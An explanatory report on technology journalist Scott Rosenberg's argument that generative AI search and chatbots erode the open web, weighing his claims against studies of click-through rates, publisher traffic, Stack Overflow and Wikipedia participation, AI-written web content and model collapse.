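# Scott Rosenberg on what AI does to the web, publishing and information

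## Who is Scott Rosenberg, and what does he take from the history of blogging?

Scott Rosenberg is a technology journalist and editor who has worked on the web since 1994. He co-founded the online magazine Salon, wrote a history of blogging called *Say Everything*, and spent more than seven years at the news company Axios. He wrote columns there, such as "AI eats the web" and "How AI tapped our brains", about generative AI (software that produces text and images on request) and its effect on the open web, the pages that anyone can publish, link to and read without going through one company's app or paywall. He argues that generative AI draws on a web that people built for one another and removes their reasons to keep building it.

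Scott Rosenberg came to the web from the San Francisco Examiner. *About Scott Rosenberg and this blog* dates his first web pages to November 1994, when he helped edit an online paper published by striking San Francisco newspaper workers. He left the Examiner the next autumn and helped post Salon's first issue in November 1995, then served as its technology editor and later its managing editor. He published *Dreaming in Code*, about the troubles of software development, in 2007 and *Say Everything* in 2009. After several other editing jobs, he joined Axios in March 2018 and became its managing editor for technology. He wrote more than 600 articles there, by his own count in *Glaze builds an archive* (Rosenberg, 2026). He left in late 2025, mostly because the daily news cycle had exhausted him, according to *Well, hello. It's been a while* (Rosenberg, 2025). The same post announced "Our Web",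 a history of the web told through individual sites, as a podcast and newsletter that he hoped to launch in 2026. By late July he had announced no launch on his blog, which still listed "Our Web" as his current project.

### How the open web worked for a blogger

A blog is a site with the newest entry at the top. In the 2000s, a blogger could write a post in a program such as Blogger or WordPress and publish it for anyone to read, without an editor's approval. Each post also had a permalink, an address that stayed the same after the post moved into the archive. Without permalinks, nobody could link reliably to a particular post. The website The History of the Web credits the rise of blogging with making them standard.

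Links helped bloggers find readers. A blogger who disagreed with a post would quote it, link to it and answer it on their own site. The first writer would notice readers arriving from there, go and look, and perhaps reply. Search engines followed the same links and sent readers who had never heard of either blogger. A site's referral traffic is the visits it receives because another service, such as a search engine, linked to it. For bloggers with no money for promotion, it was the main way to be found. The blogosphere was the network of blogs that linked to and answered one another, but Rosenberg told PBS NewsHour's *Conversation* (2009) that there were myriad blogospheres, some of which drew millions of visitors while others were closer to a group of friends.

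The openness of blogs also let programs copy them, which few bloggers can have had in mind. AI companies have copied enormous numbers of openly available pages as training data, the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns. A blogger might hear back from a reader who follows a link to a post, but not from a model trained on it.

### The argument of *Say Everything*

Rosenberg first saw blogs as a professional at Salon, whose editors had laid out their site like a print magazine, with a table of contents. People making small personal sites put the latest item on top instead. In *The Bloggers' Historian*, Walker's interview with him for the magazine Reason, Rosenberg recalls that he thought their work entirely different from his own but kept going back to their pages. He came to think that putting the newest items first suited the web, and pointed out that Tim Berners-Lee's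 first website was already a list in that order.

His history begins with a handful of people. By the mid-1990s, Justin Hall, who wrote a very frank diary, and Dave Winer, a software developer, were posting to their personal sites. Jorn Barger coined the word "WebLog" for his running list of links to pages he liked. More people could take part after Evan Williams launched Blogger in 1999, but for its first year it worked only for enthusiasts who already had their own web domain. Rosenberg opens the book itself, though, with the attacks of September 11, 2001, when bloggers in New York and elsewhere wrote down what they were seeing. Nieman Reports' *Blogging* quotes a passage in which he writes that conventional wisdom at the time held that web content was "dead".

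*Saying everything in Albany* (Rosenberg, 2010) describes his visit to a college where half a dozen classes were using the book. He also gave a talk there challenging common complaints about bloggers, including that they were narcissistic and shallow. Blogging was widespread by then. At a party for Blogger's tenth birthday in September 2009, a member of Google's Blogger team said that between 9 and 10 million people had posted or commented on its blogs in the previous month, and that they were writing about 270,000 words a minute.

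Hardly any of these people were paid. Rosenberg warned TIME in 2009 against generalising about millions of bloggers, but he thought the press had focused on those who resembled journalists and missed a far larger group, who wrote to express themselves and to find out what writing in public was like. Links and replies also let writers compare their thinking with other people's, which is what he meant by saying that blogging lets us "think out loud together". At the Blogger party, a co-founder of BlogHer, a network for bloggers, reported that its members blogged mainly for fun, self-expression and networking, and always ranked making money last. These are self-reports from one network, and people may well prefer to name the nicer motives. But Penguin Random House, the publisher of *Say Everything* (2009), says in its summary of the book that most bloggers write for only a handful of readers,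 and it is hard to see how money could explain that.

Rosenberg drew a business lesson from this in March 2010, when magazine publishers hoped that Apple's new iPad would let them charge for their work again. He had seen the same excitement over CD-ROMs in the early 1990s. Media companies put encyclopedias and magazines on the discs, but few people bought them, and the industry mostly vanished once web browsers arrived. He argued that the web won largely because it made it easy for everyone to add their own voice, and people prefer dealing with one another to polished, static information. He concluded that publishers would struggle to charge for articles while so many people were happily writing for each other for free.

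He also thought that bloggers, while arguing and telling stories, were leaving a valuable record of their time without planning to. "Blogging is like auto-save for our entire culture," Rosenberg said in a 2010 talk to WordPress users in San Francisco. He told Walker that future historians would have material from a much wider range of people than ever before. The comparison to auto-save is a little generous, because somebody has to keep paying for the server. Rosenberg's own archive survived his years at Axios only because he moved it when his hosting company left the business.

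### Carr's objection

Nicholas Carr, who writes critically about technology, compared bloggers to ham radio operators. Amateurs with home-made sets filled the air in the early days of broadcasting, but within roughly two decades companies had absorbed what they did. Carr thought the same thing was happening to bloggers, only faster. Internet News' *Blogs?* quotes him predicting that a few bloggers would become very successful and that large media companies would then absorb them. He added that blogs that made money tended to hire more writers and lose the single voice that had made them blogs. Condé Nast was then buying Ars Technica, a technology site that had started out independent, which gave his view some support.

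In *Was Blogging Just a Fad?*, a passage from the book that the website Gawker reprinted, Rosenberg argues that new media are promoted as replacements for old media but nearly always change the old media's role instead. Radio survived television, and cinemas survived home video. He expected Facebook and Twitter to take over quick messages to friends and leave blogs with longer, more considered writing. He thought people would keep blogging because it gave them independence. Other people largely define you on a social network, he wrote, whereas bloggers need nobody's permission to speak and nobody can shut them up.

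This is a good answer to the claim that blogging was a fad, but Carr's point was about who ends up with the audience. A form can last for decades after most of its audience has gone elsewhere, as ham radio has survived as a hobby. Rosenberg partly concedes this when he says that a blog depends on links from others. If those links dwindle, the blogger is as free as before but reaches fewer people. Rosenberg's own blog offers some slight support for Carr, since he all but abandoned it when he joined Axios and did not post again for nearly eight years.

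*Say Everything* came out thirteen years before ChatGPT and shouldn't be read as a theory of AI. Rosenberg mentions the old blogosphere in his Axios columns on AI search but does not name the book, so the connection between them is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If people wrote mainly for the company and the replies, a service that uses their writing without sending readers back to it takes away some of their reason to write. The argument applies less well to professional publishers, who needed the visits to sell advertising and subscriptions.

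### His view of AI

Rosenberg's doubts about chatbots go back at least to June 2016, when the organisers of a conference on bots drafted him on the spot to give a short talk. He called it "Fiduciary responsibilities of agents and bots". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a duty to put another person's interests ahead of their own. Rosenberg wrote that September that people used to imagine "intelligent agent" software would represent its user, but the chatbots then appearing represented somebody else, usually a large company. The question of whom the software works for also applies when a chatbot decides which sources a reader sees, though Rosenberg was not talking about search or publishers at the time.

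In December 2023, Rosenberg (2023) argued more fully in *AI's colossal puppet show* that AI is a tool whose goals and capabilities all come from people. He proposed that people stop saying "AI did this" or "AI made that", because the more independence we ascribe to AI, the more easily the people who design and direct it can dodge responsibility for its errors. He suggested picturing a big puppet instead of a robot. His example was a flood of AI-generated pictures of carved wooden dogs on Facebook, every one of which a person had used AI to make and spread. He thought people make this mistake easily because they are quick to see a personality in anything that talks. Back in the 1960s, users were already confiding in a simple therapist program called Eliza. He also thought the mistake suited AI companies, since developers who cannot explain what their product does can use the idea that it has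 a mind of its own as an excuse.

Rosenberg acknowledged that this sounds like the slogan that guns don't kill people. But he concluded that technology speeds up harm that people were already inclined to do, so society has a legitimate interest in limiting it.

This seems right as advice about blame. Gebru and Bender made a similar argument in 2026 in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, where they complained that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. The puppet comparison is weaker as a description of the technology, since Rosenberg himself concedes that developers often cannot trace the strings between what they intended and what the system does. One can hold a company fully responsible for a system without believing that anyone chose each thing it does. The word "given" is also questionable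 in his claim that everything an AI program does starts with the instructions and data "that people have given it". Bloggers gave their writing to readers, but whether they also gave it to AI developers is a large part of what writers and AI companies now disagree about.

In July 2026 Rosenberg described himself as having "largely been a gen-AI skeptic" since ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that the industry is always two years away from AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) or from superintelligence. He also had no patience for benchmarks and wanted to see everyday accomplishments. He then reported one himself. An AI coding agent had built him an app to archive his Axios articles, a job other tools had failed at for three years.

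Measurements of AI models are hard to reconcile with a general scepticism about what AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long the people take, not how long the model runs. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, puts GPT-5, which it added that August, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added a newer model, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. That November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on public models for METR and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast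 and becoming harder to measure. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and that the people it times are more like new hires than someone who knows the project.

His distrust of benchmarks has more support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI's use inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still calls the models' real-world abilities impressive.

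The joke about dates has aged less well, because one forecasting group's date is no longer receding. In August 2026 the group's most bullish member gave even odds that, before 2029, AI would be good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected this to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, though they may be wrong.

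Rosenberg's argument about the web does not depend on AI being weak, because the better a chatbot answers, the less reason people have to open the page the answer came from.

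## What happens to the web when AI answers replace links?

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-generated summaries at the top of search results, to everyone in the United States. Rosenberg responded the same week with a column for Axios, *AI eats the web* (2024). That summer, Novosedlik (2024) repeated several of his points, attributing them to him, in *Is it the end of Google Search as we know it?*

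### The argument and the broken turntable

Rosenberg's example is a demonstration from Google's developer conference, in which a Google executive pointed her phone at a broken turntable. The tone arm kept sliding off the records, but she didn't know what the part was called, so she could hardly type a search for it. Google's AI identified the part, worked out the turntable's make and model, and explained how to fix it. Rosenberg thought this was cool and arguably more efficient than the old way. Ten years earlier, the executive might have asked on an enthusiasts' forum and received many cantankerous replies from people who knew a lot about turntables.

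The argument runs as follows. Google now answers in its own voice, using what people have written on their sites. Readers who already have an answer are less likely to open the pages behind it. Publishers and shops then lose money, but Rosenberg also had in mind the people who wrote for free, to build a reputation, help others or meet like-minded people. He named Wikipedia, Reddit and the remnants of the old blogosphere as places that grew up without much of a profit motive. All of those rewards depend on somebody turning up. If nobody does, he found it hard to see why people would keep contributing "fodder for AI to regurgitate". They would publish less, and future AI models would have poorer and staler human writing to learn from. (This is a separate worry from model collapse, the damage done when models train on other models' output.)

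Rosenberg conceded that Google still lists ordinary results below the summaries, and he noted the company's argument that plenty of traffic would continue as before. He also acknowledged that social media had begun breaking up the open web long before, by drawing people's energy into sites he compared to giant private malls. He expected the change to take years and described the web as "withering, not collapsing". These concessions are sensible, but they make his argument harder to test, because a slow decline caused by AI looks much like one that was already under way.

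Rosenberg's argument is about experts losing readers, but in the turntable example they also lose questions, because the owner never posts hers on the forum. More prominent links under an AI answer might help with the loss of readers, but they would do little to bring back the questions.

A year later, Axios extended the worry from search to browsers in *AI leaves web in the lurch* (2025). Axios thanked Rosenberg and a colleague for editing the June newsletter that carried the piece but named no author, so it is safer to credit the argument to Axios. Firefox was testing summaries that appear when a user hovers over a link, and The Browser Company had stopped developing its Arc browser in favour of Dia, a browser centred on AI. Google was making AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation with a chatbot, a standard feature.

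Axios also said that AI companies had already copied nearly all of the old web, and predicted that valuable new writing would probably sit behind subscription paywalls or depend on memberships and grants. Some people were imagining a "dark forest" web of creative communities that deliberately cut themselves off from Silicon Valley's platforms. This changes the argument, because people might keep writing but stop doing it in the open.

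### Do summaries stop people clicking?

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025, then reran their 68,879 different Google searches in April and found that 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

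In Pew's data, searches that brought up a summary produced about 80 clicks on ordinary results per 1,000 searches, plus 10 or so on links in the summaries, compared with 150 for searches without one. The overall loss to websites was much smaller because most searches had no summary. Even if the summaries caused the whole gap, 1,000 searches of all kinds would have produced about 139 clicks instead of 150, a loss of roughly 7%.

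The gap alone doesn't show that the summaries caused it, because Google doesn't show them at random. In Pew's data, summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "when", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its site, while someone who asks the date of the next full moon might have left without clicking anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, controlling for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but they were careful not to claim that summaries caused it.

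Google made much the same objection when Pew's figures came out. Ingram, in *The Google link economy is dying and it's not coming back*, quotes its complaint about a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Two weeks later Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with the year before. She said that people were searching more, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the reader doesn't quickly go back. She accepted that some sites were losing traffic while others, such as forums and sites with first-hand accounts, were gaining it. The post gave no figures that an outsider could check. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* summarises a later interview in which she said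 AI mostly removes visits where people grab a quick fact and leave.

An experiment avoids the problem with Pew's data. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who kept an extension in Chrome for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space, which participants generally didn't notice. A third group was sent to AI Mode, but too many of them dropped out or bypassed the extension for a firm conclusion. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people made 0.61 clicks per search on ordinary results without it and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38%. On other searches the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the fall.

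This undermines most of Google's defence. People who saw summaries did not search more often. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall slightly higher, at 39.8%, and add that visitors who clicked through from pages with summaries did not stay longer. People without summaries did not report more trouble finding things, so the convenience that Rosenberg granted may also be smaller than it looks. The participants were fairly active desktop users, who may not be typical. But summaries appeared on 42% of their searches, more than twice the share in Pew's data a year earlier, so Pew's figures probably understate the present loss.

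Rosenberg also warned that AI answers could cut into Google's income from search advertising, which would give the company a reason to be careful. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on adverts, so Google may have less to fear than Rosenberg supposed from a decline of the web, at least in the short run.

Estimates for a single site can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) matched about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. American readers got AI Overviews in May 2024, while most German and French readers did not that year. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to both the German and French versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and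 many searches there showed no summary, so the effect on readers who saw one must have been larger.

Chatbots send out even fewer readers than Google does. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed the browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. The households visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The comparison is a bit unfair, since people also use ChatGPT for tasks that don't require a website, such as getting help with a letter. But by November 2026 OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only requests for which it looked something up on the web.

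### What has happened to publishers?

Small publishers have lost the most search traffic. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of sites, gave Axios the figures for *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*.

| Publisher's daily page views | Fall in search referrals over two years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 47% |
| More than 100,000 | 22% |

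Chatbots made up less than 1% of referrals, far too few to replace the referrals that had been lost. Yet total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal for a year without a big election. Many readers were evidently arriving through newsletters and apps or going straight to the site. Large, well-known publishers can encourage that, but it is much harder for small sites that relied on strangers finding them through Google, as most independent writers did.

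Chartbeat's figures compare traffic before and after, so they can't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. They are also easy to exaggerate. In July 2026, Axios' *The digital world disruption* described a "total collapse" of Google Search traffic, then cited Chartbeat's figure of a 34% fall over the past year.

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, tried to find when the losses began. They collected estimates of daily visits to 30 large news sites, including CNN and the New York Times, from October 2022 to mid-2025, and used a statistical procedure to identify dates when traffic dropped to a new level. They then compared the news sites with 100 large retail sites in the six months before and after each date, reasoning that a chatbot can summarise an article but can't replace a shop. News traffic fell by about 13% relative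 to the retail sites, but only after August 2024. It did not collapse after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 or as soon as AI Overviews arrived.

The date roughly fits Rosenberg's argument, but visits from Google held fairly steady around August 2024. Most of the loss was in direct traffic, such as readers who type in a site's address. Those readers may have started asking a chatbot for the news, but Zhao and Berman couldn't see people's chats. The months after August 2024 also included a presidential election and the Christmas shopping season, which affect news sites and shops differently. I therefore wouldn't treat the 13% as a measure of AI search.

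Most of the steep falls in search traffic that Chartbeat recorded came after the period Zhao and Berman examined most closely, so Google's summaries may have begun to hurt large publishers only later.

They also looked at what happened when publishers tried to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy a site's pages. A site can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, and about 80% of the 30 publishers did this to OpenAI's at some point. Total visits to publishers that blocked AI crawlers fell by about 10% over the next 12 weeks. Some of the lost visits may have come from crawlers. A separate panel of human readers showed a similar fall, but that estimate was too noisy to rule out no change. Publishers that block AI crawlers may therefore lose some human readers too.

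Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers were advertising fewer jobs for writers and editors, as they probably would be if AI were already causing them to produce less. The editorial share of publishers' job postings went up. The researchers also found about 50% more advertising and tracking components on news pages, relative to retail sites, which suggests that publishers were trying to earn more from each remaining visit.

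### Do unpaid contributors stop?

On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, contributors have behaved much as Rosenberg expected. Members asked 207,000 questions in March 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. AI can't explain all of the decline, because the number peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. Rude responses on the site may also have played a part. In *Stack Underflow*, Tangermann quotes a remark that people were glad to have a tool that didn't call their questions stupid. But the recent fall has been very fast, from more than 21,000 questions in January 2025 to 3,607 that December.

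Easy questions disappeared first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic ones fell from about a third of questions before ChatGPT to under 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but these are shares of a shrinking total, and most of the advanced questions seem to have disappeared too. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, counted 1.8 million questions in the two years around ChatGPT's release, or about 75,000 a month. If Python is typical, advanced questions fell from roughly 11,000 a month in that period to fewer than 2,000 in December 2025.

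Kim and colleagues also grouped members by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. Those who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers in the year after it. These are the experts Rosenberg was worried about, but they may have cut back for reasons other than his. Members who had mainly asked questions were asking fewer, so there was less to answer, as on the turntable forum. They were also posting more answers, which increasingly resembled ChatGPT's and which askers accepted less often. Whatever the experts' reasons, a question put to a chatbot leaves no public page for the next person to find.

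Experts can also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. On a sister site for developers who use Ethereum, a blockchain platform, the members with the highest reputation scores wrote 54% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 11% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, and questions on the site fell from 8,316 that year to 873 in 2025.

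Reddit, one of Rosenberg's examples, has held up better. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and money, with 90 hobby communities. They estimate that posts in the advice communities rose by 5% relative to the others in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, and they rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found false effects as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Activity in different online communities often diverges for other reasons, and it is easy to mistake this for an effect of AI.

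That is a fair warning about the Stack Overflow research, but ordinary drift hardly explains the loss of five-sixths of the questions in under a year. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison also ends in May 2023, when chatbots were new. But they cite later research in which AI Overviews increased comments in Reddit communities by 12%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that this may be because the summaries cite Reddit so often. So AI search can sometimes increase participation, at least on a site it cites often.

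Wikipedia has lost readers, but it is not clear that it has lost editors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, as Pew Research Center notes. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia says AI bots and summaries are hurting Wikipedia's traffic*. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the foundation warns that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. That is almost exactly Rosenberg's argument, but it is a forecast. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles, while the evidence of fewer edits was inconclusive. Editors may react more slowly than readers. They also get much of their company from other editors,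 who are still there when readers get their answers from Google.

None of these studies follows personal bloggers, the writers Rosenberg knows best. Losing visitors may affect them more than Wikipedia's editors, since a blogger without visitors has hardly anyone to talk to. Bloggers are also hard to count, because one who leaves the open web for a paid newsletter or a private group can look from the outside like one who has stopped writing.

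## What does a flood of AI-made content do to readers and to AI models?

In August 2023, Rosenberg and his Axios colleague Ina Fried argued in *AI could choke on its own exhaust as it fills the web* that AI-made content would give readers far more material and make it harder to check. They also argued that AI models would start learning from other models' output, which researchers had begun to warn could ruin the models.

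Their examples of the danger to readers were recent. MSN, Microsoft's news site, had recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists as a good place to visit on an empty stomach. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found more than 400 sites that seemed to do little more than run human-written stories through an AI program and publish the results. These copies take visits from the original publications and make first-hand reporting harder to find. The food bank is the weaker example, because Microsoft said that unsupervised AI was not to blame. If that is true, a person was also involved, and by Rosenberg's own puppet comparison that person would be responsible.

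AI text has since reached ordinary newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested 186,000 articles from that summer with an AI detector, a program that looks for wording typical of AI. The detector flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-written. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. Flagged articles were also about eight times as likely as others to contain made-up claims. AI may not be the only cause, since its use was more common in small local papers, which probably have fewer people to check facts.

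### How much of the web is AI-made?

Fried and Rosenberg cited unnamed experts' estimate that AI could soon account for as much as 90% of information online. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had predicted in 2022 that AI content would reach that share by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Several groups have since measured how much of the web's text is AI-made, mostly using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that is also a major source of training data. Pew's researchers sampled English-language pages for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covered all languages. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, Graphite, a company that advises businesses on how to appear in AI search,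 counted only newly published articles.

| Source | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages published since ChatGPT's launch | More than a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Graphite | New articles since early 2025 | About 50% |

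Much of the spread comes from what each group counted. Many web pages are too old to have been written by AI, so the share is higher among new ones. The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, because both groups used the same archive and one of the same detectors. Language doesn't explain it, since AI text is more common in English. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, whereas Pew reported the share of pages flagged. Pew Research Center also notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, which makes its figure for newer pages uncertain.

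None of these figures is close to 90%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, and at that pace it would reach 90% around 2034. The original forecast was clearly wrong about the date for text, but it also covered images and video, which these studies did not measure.

AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI had written or edited 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. Readers who follow links from well-known sites should therefore see less AI text. But small businesses and personal sites are in the lowest-ranked group, so readers now have to find an unknown blogger among many AI-written pages.

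### How model collapse works

AI models trained on the output of other models can lose words that people use. If a word makes up 1% of what people write, a random sample of 100 words has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing it. A simple model that copies the word frequencies in a sample without the word would never produce it. A second model trained only on the first one's output couldn't learn that the word exists.

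If the word does get into the sample, it may turn up two or three times and become more common than it should be. But it could still drop out in the next round, and the chance that it has vanished after two rounds is about 53%. Frequent words are much safer, so the rare ones disappear first. Eventually, only one word is left. Real language models train on vastly more text and can give some probability to phrases they haven't seen, so they lose information more slowly. Still, a fact that appears on only a few pages is at risk in much the same way as the rare word.

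Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this on a real language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement for the whole set, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this for nine generations. Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Their output became more predictable overall, but they also began to write things the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly. The researchers generated text with a method that favours the most likely wording, which probably made the output even more predictable.

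According to *This is AI's brain on AI* (2024), Shumailov told Axios that the risk was greatest for information about underrepresented groups and for languages that rarely appear in training data. The same should hold for the expertise shared on a turntable forum.

In the Nature experiment, researchers discarded most or all of the human text in each round, which AI companies have no reason to do. For *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write as many stories as the original set contained. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all the earlier ones. Errors grew from one generation to the next only when the new stories replaced the old ones.

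They also proved this for a simpler model that fits a straight line to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the previous data, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so the added errors shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never passes 1.65.

This is good evidence that collapse isn't inevitable, but it has limits. The models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the language experiment contained no human writing. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, quality held up fairly well when data accumulated, but the later models seemed to stop drawing glasses, so an average measure of quality can look fine while uncommon details disappear.

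Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This need not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, conclude that the catastrophic versions of collapse rest on unrealistic assumptions but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. The amount of human data needed to prevent collapse is also unsettled, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) puts it higher than earlier work implied.

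Carefully made synthetic text can even speed up training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone gave no such advantage, and AI-written textbooks alone did notably worse. The experiments covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so we can conclude little from them about what happens after many rounds.

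### Has AI run short of human writing?

The newest AI models haven't become worse or improved more slowly, as they should have if AI-made content were damaging them. Between early 2025 and late 2026, the software tasks that METR uses to measure AI became many times longer. AI companies can filter what they collect, keep their older copies of the web and pay people for new material. An executive at Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, told Fried and Rosenberg in 2023 that the company wasn't especially worried about the state of the public web, because it relied on people to label and judge material and also trained models on customers' internal documents.

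This kind of progress doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Developers can train a model on its own correct answers to programming or mathematics problems because a computer can check them. A computer can't check in the same way whether a restaurant has closed or a repair works on an old turntable. Somebody has to find out and write it down. An archive from before 2023 may be free of AI text, but it doesn't cover anything that has happened since.

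For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the AI company Pleias and their collaborators expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into a synthetic training set of almost 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on it scored within 5 percentage points of a similar-sized model from Qwen, a leading Chinese model family, on multiple-choice tests, despite training on far less text. It did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The facts in the synthetic text came largely from articles that unpaid volunteers had written and checked, which supports Rosenberg's view that AI depends on human writing.

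Chatbots now get much of their current information by searching the web. Early chatbots couldn't do this and were often out of date, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). Search keeps a model current without retraining it, but any AI-written pages it turns up can influence the answer.

In June 2026 Graphite published *AI Search Collapse*, a simulation of what could follow. It started with questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and the pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited in answering them. A model answered each question ten times from those pages. Graphite then had the model turn one answer into an article, added the article to the sources and asked again. After five rounds, all ten answers to the streamer question named exactly the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half of the original answers now appeared in all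 ten, and another who had been mentioned frequently was gone.

Graphite counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. If the answers didn't list names, it counted the question as collapsed when every pair of answers it compared had essentially the same meaning. By that measure, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. About three-quarters or more collapsed even when the original pages remained available throughout. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), an academic version, reports the same results.

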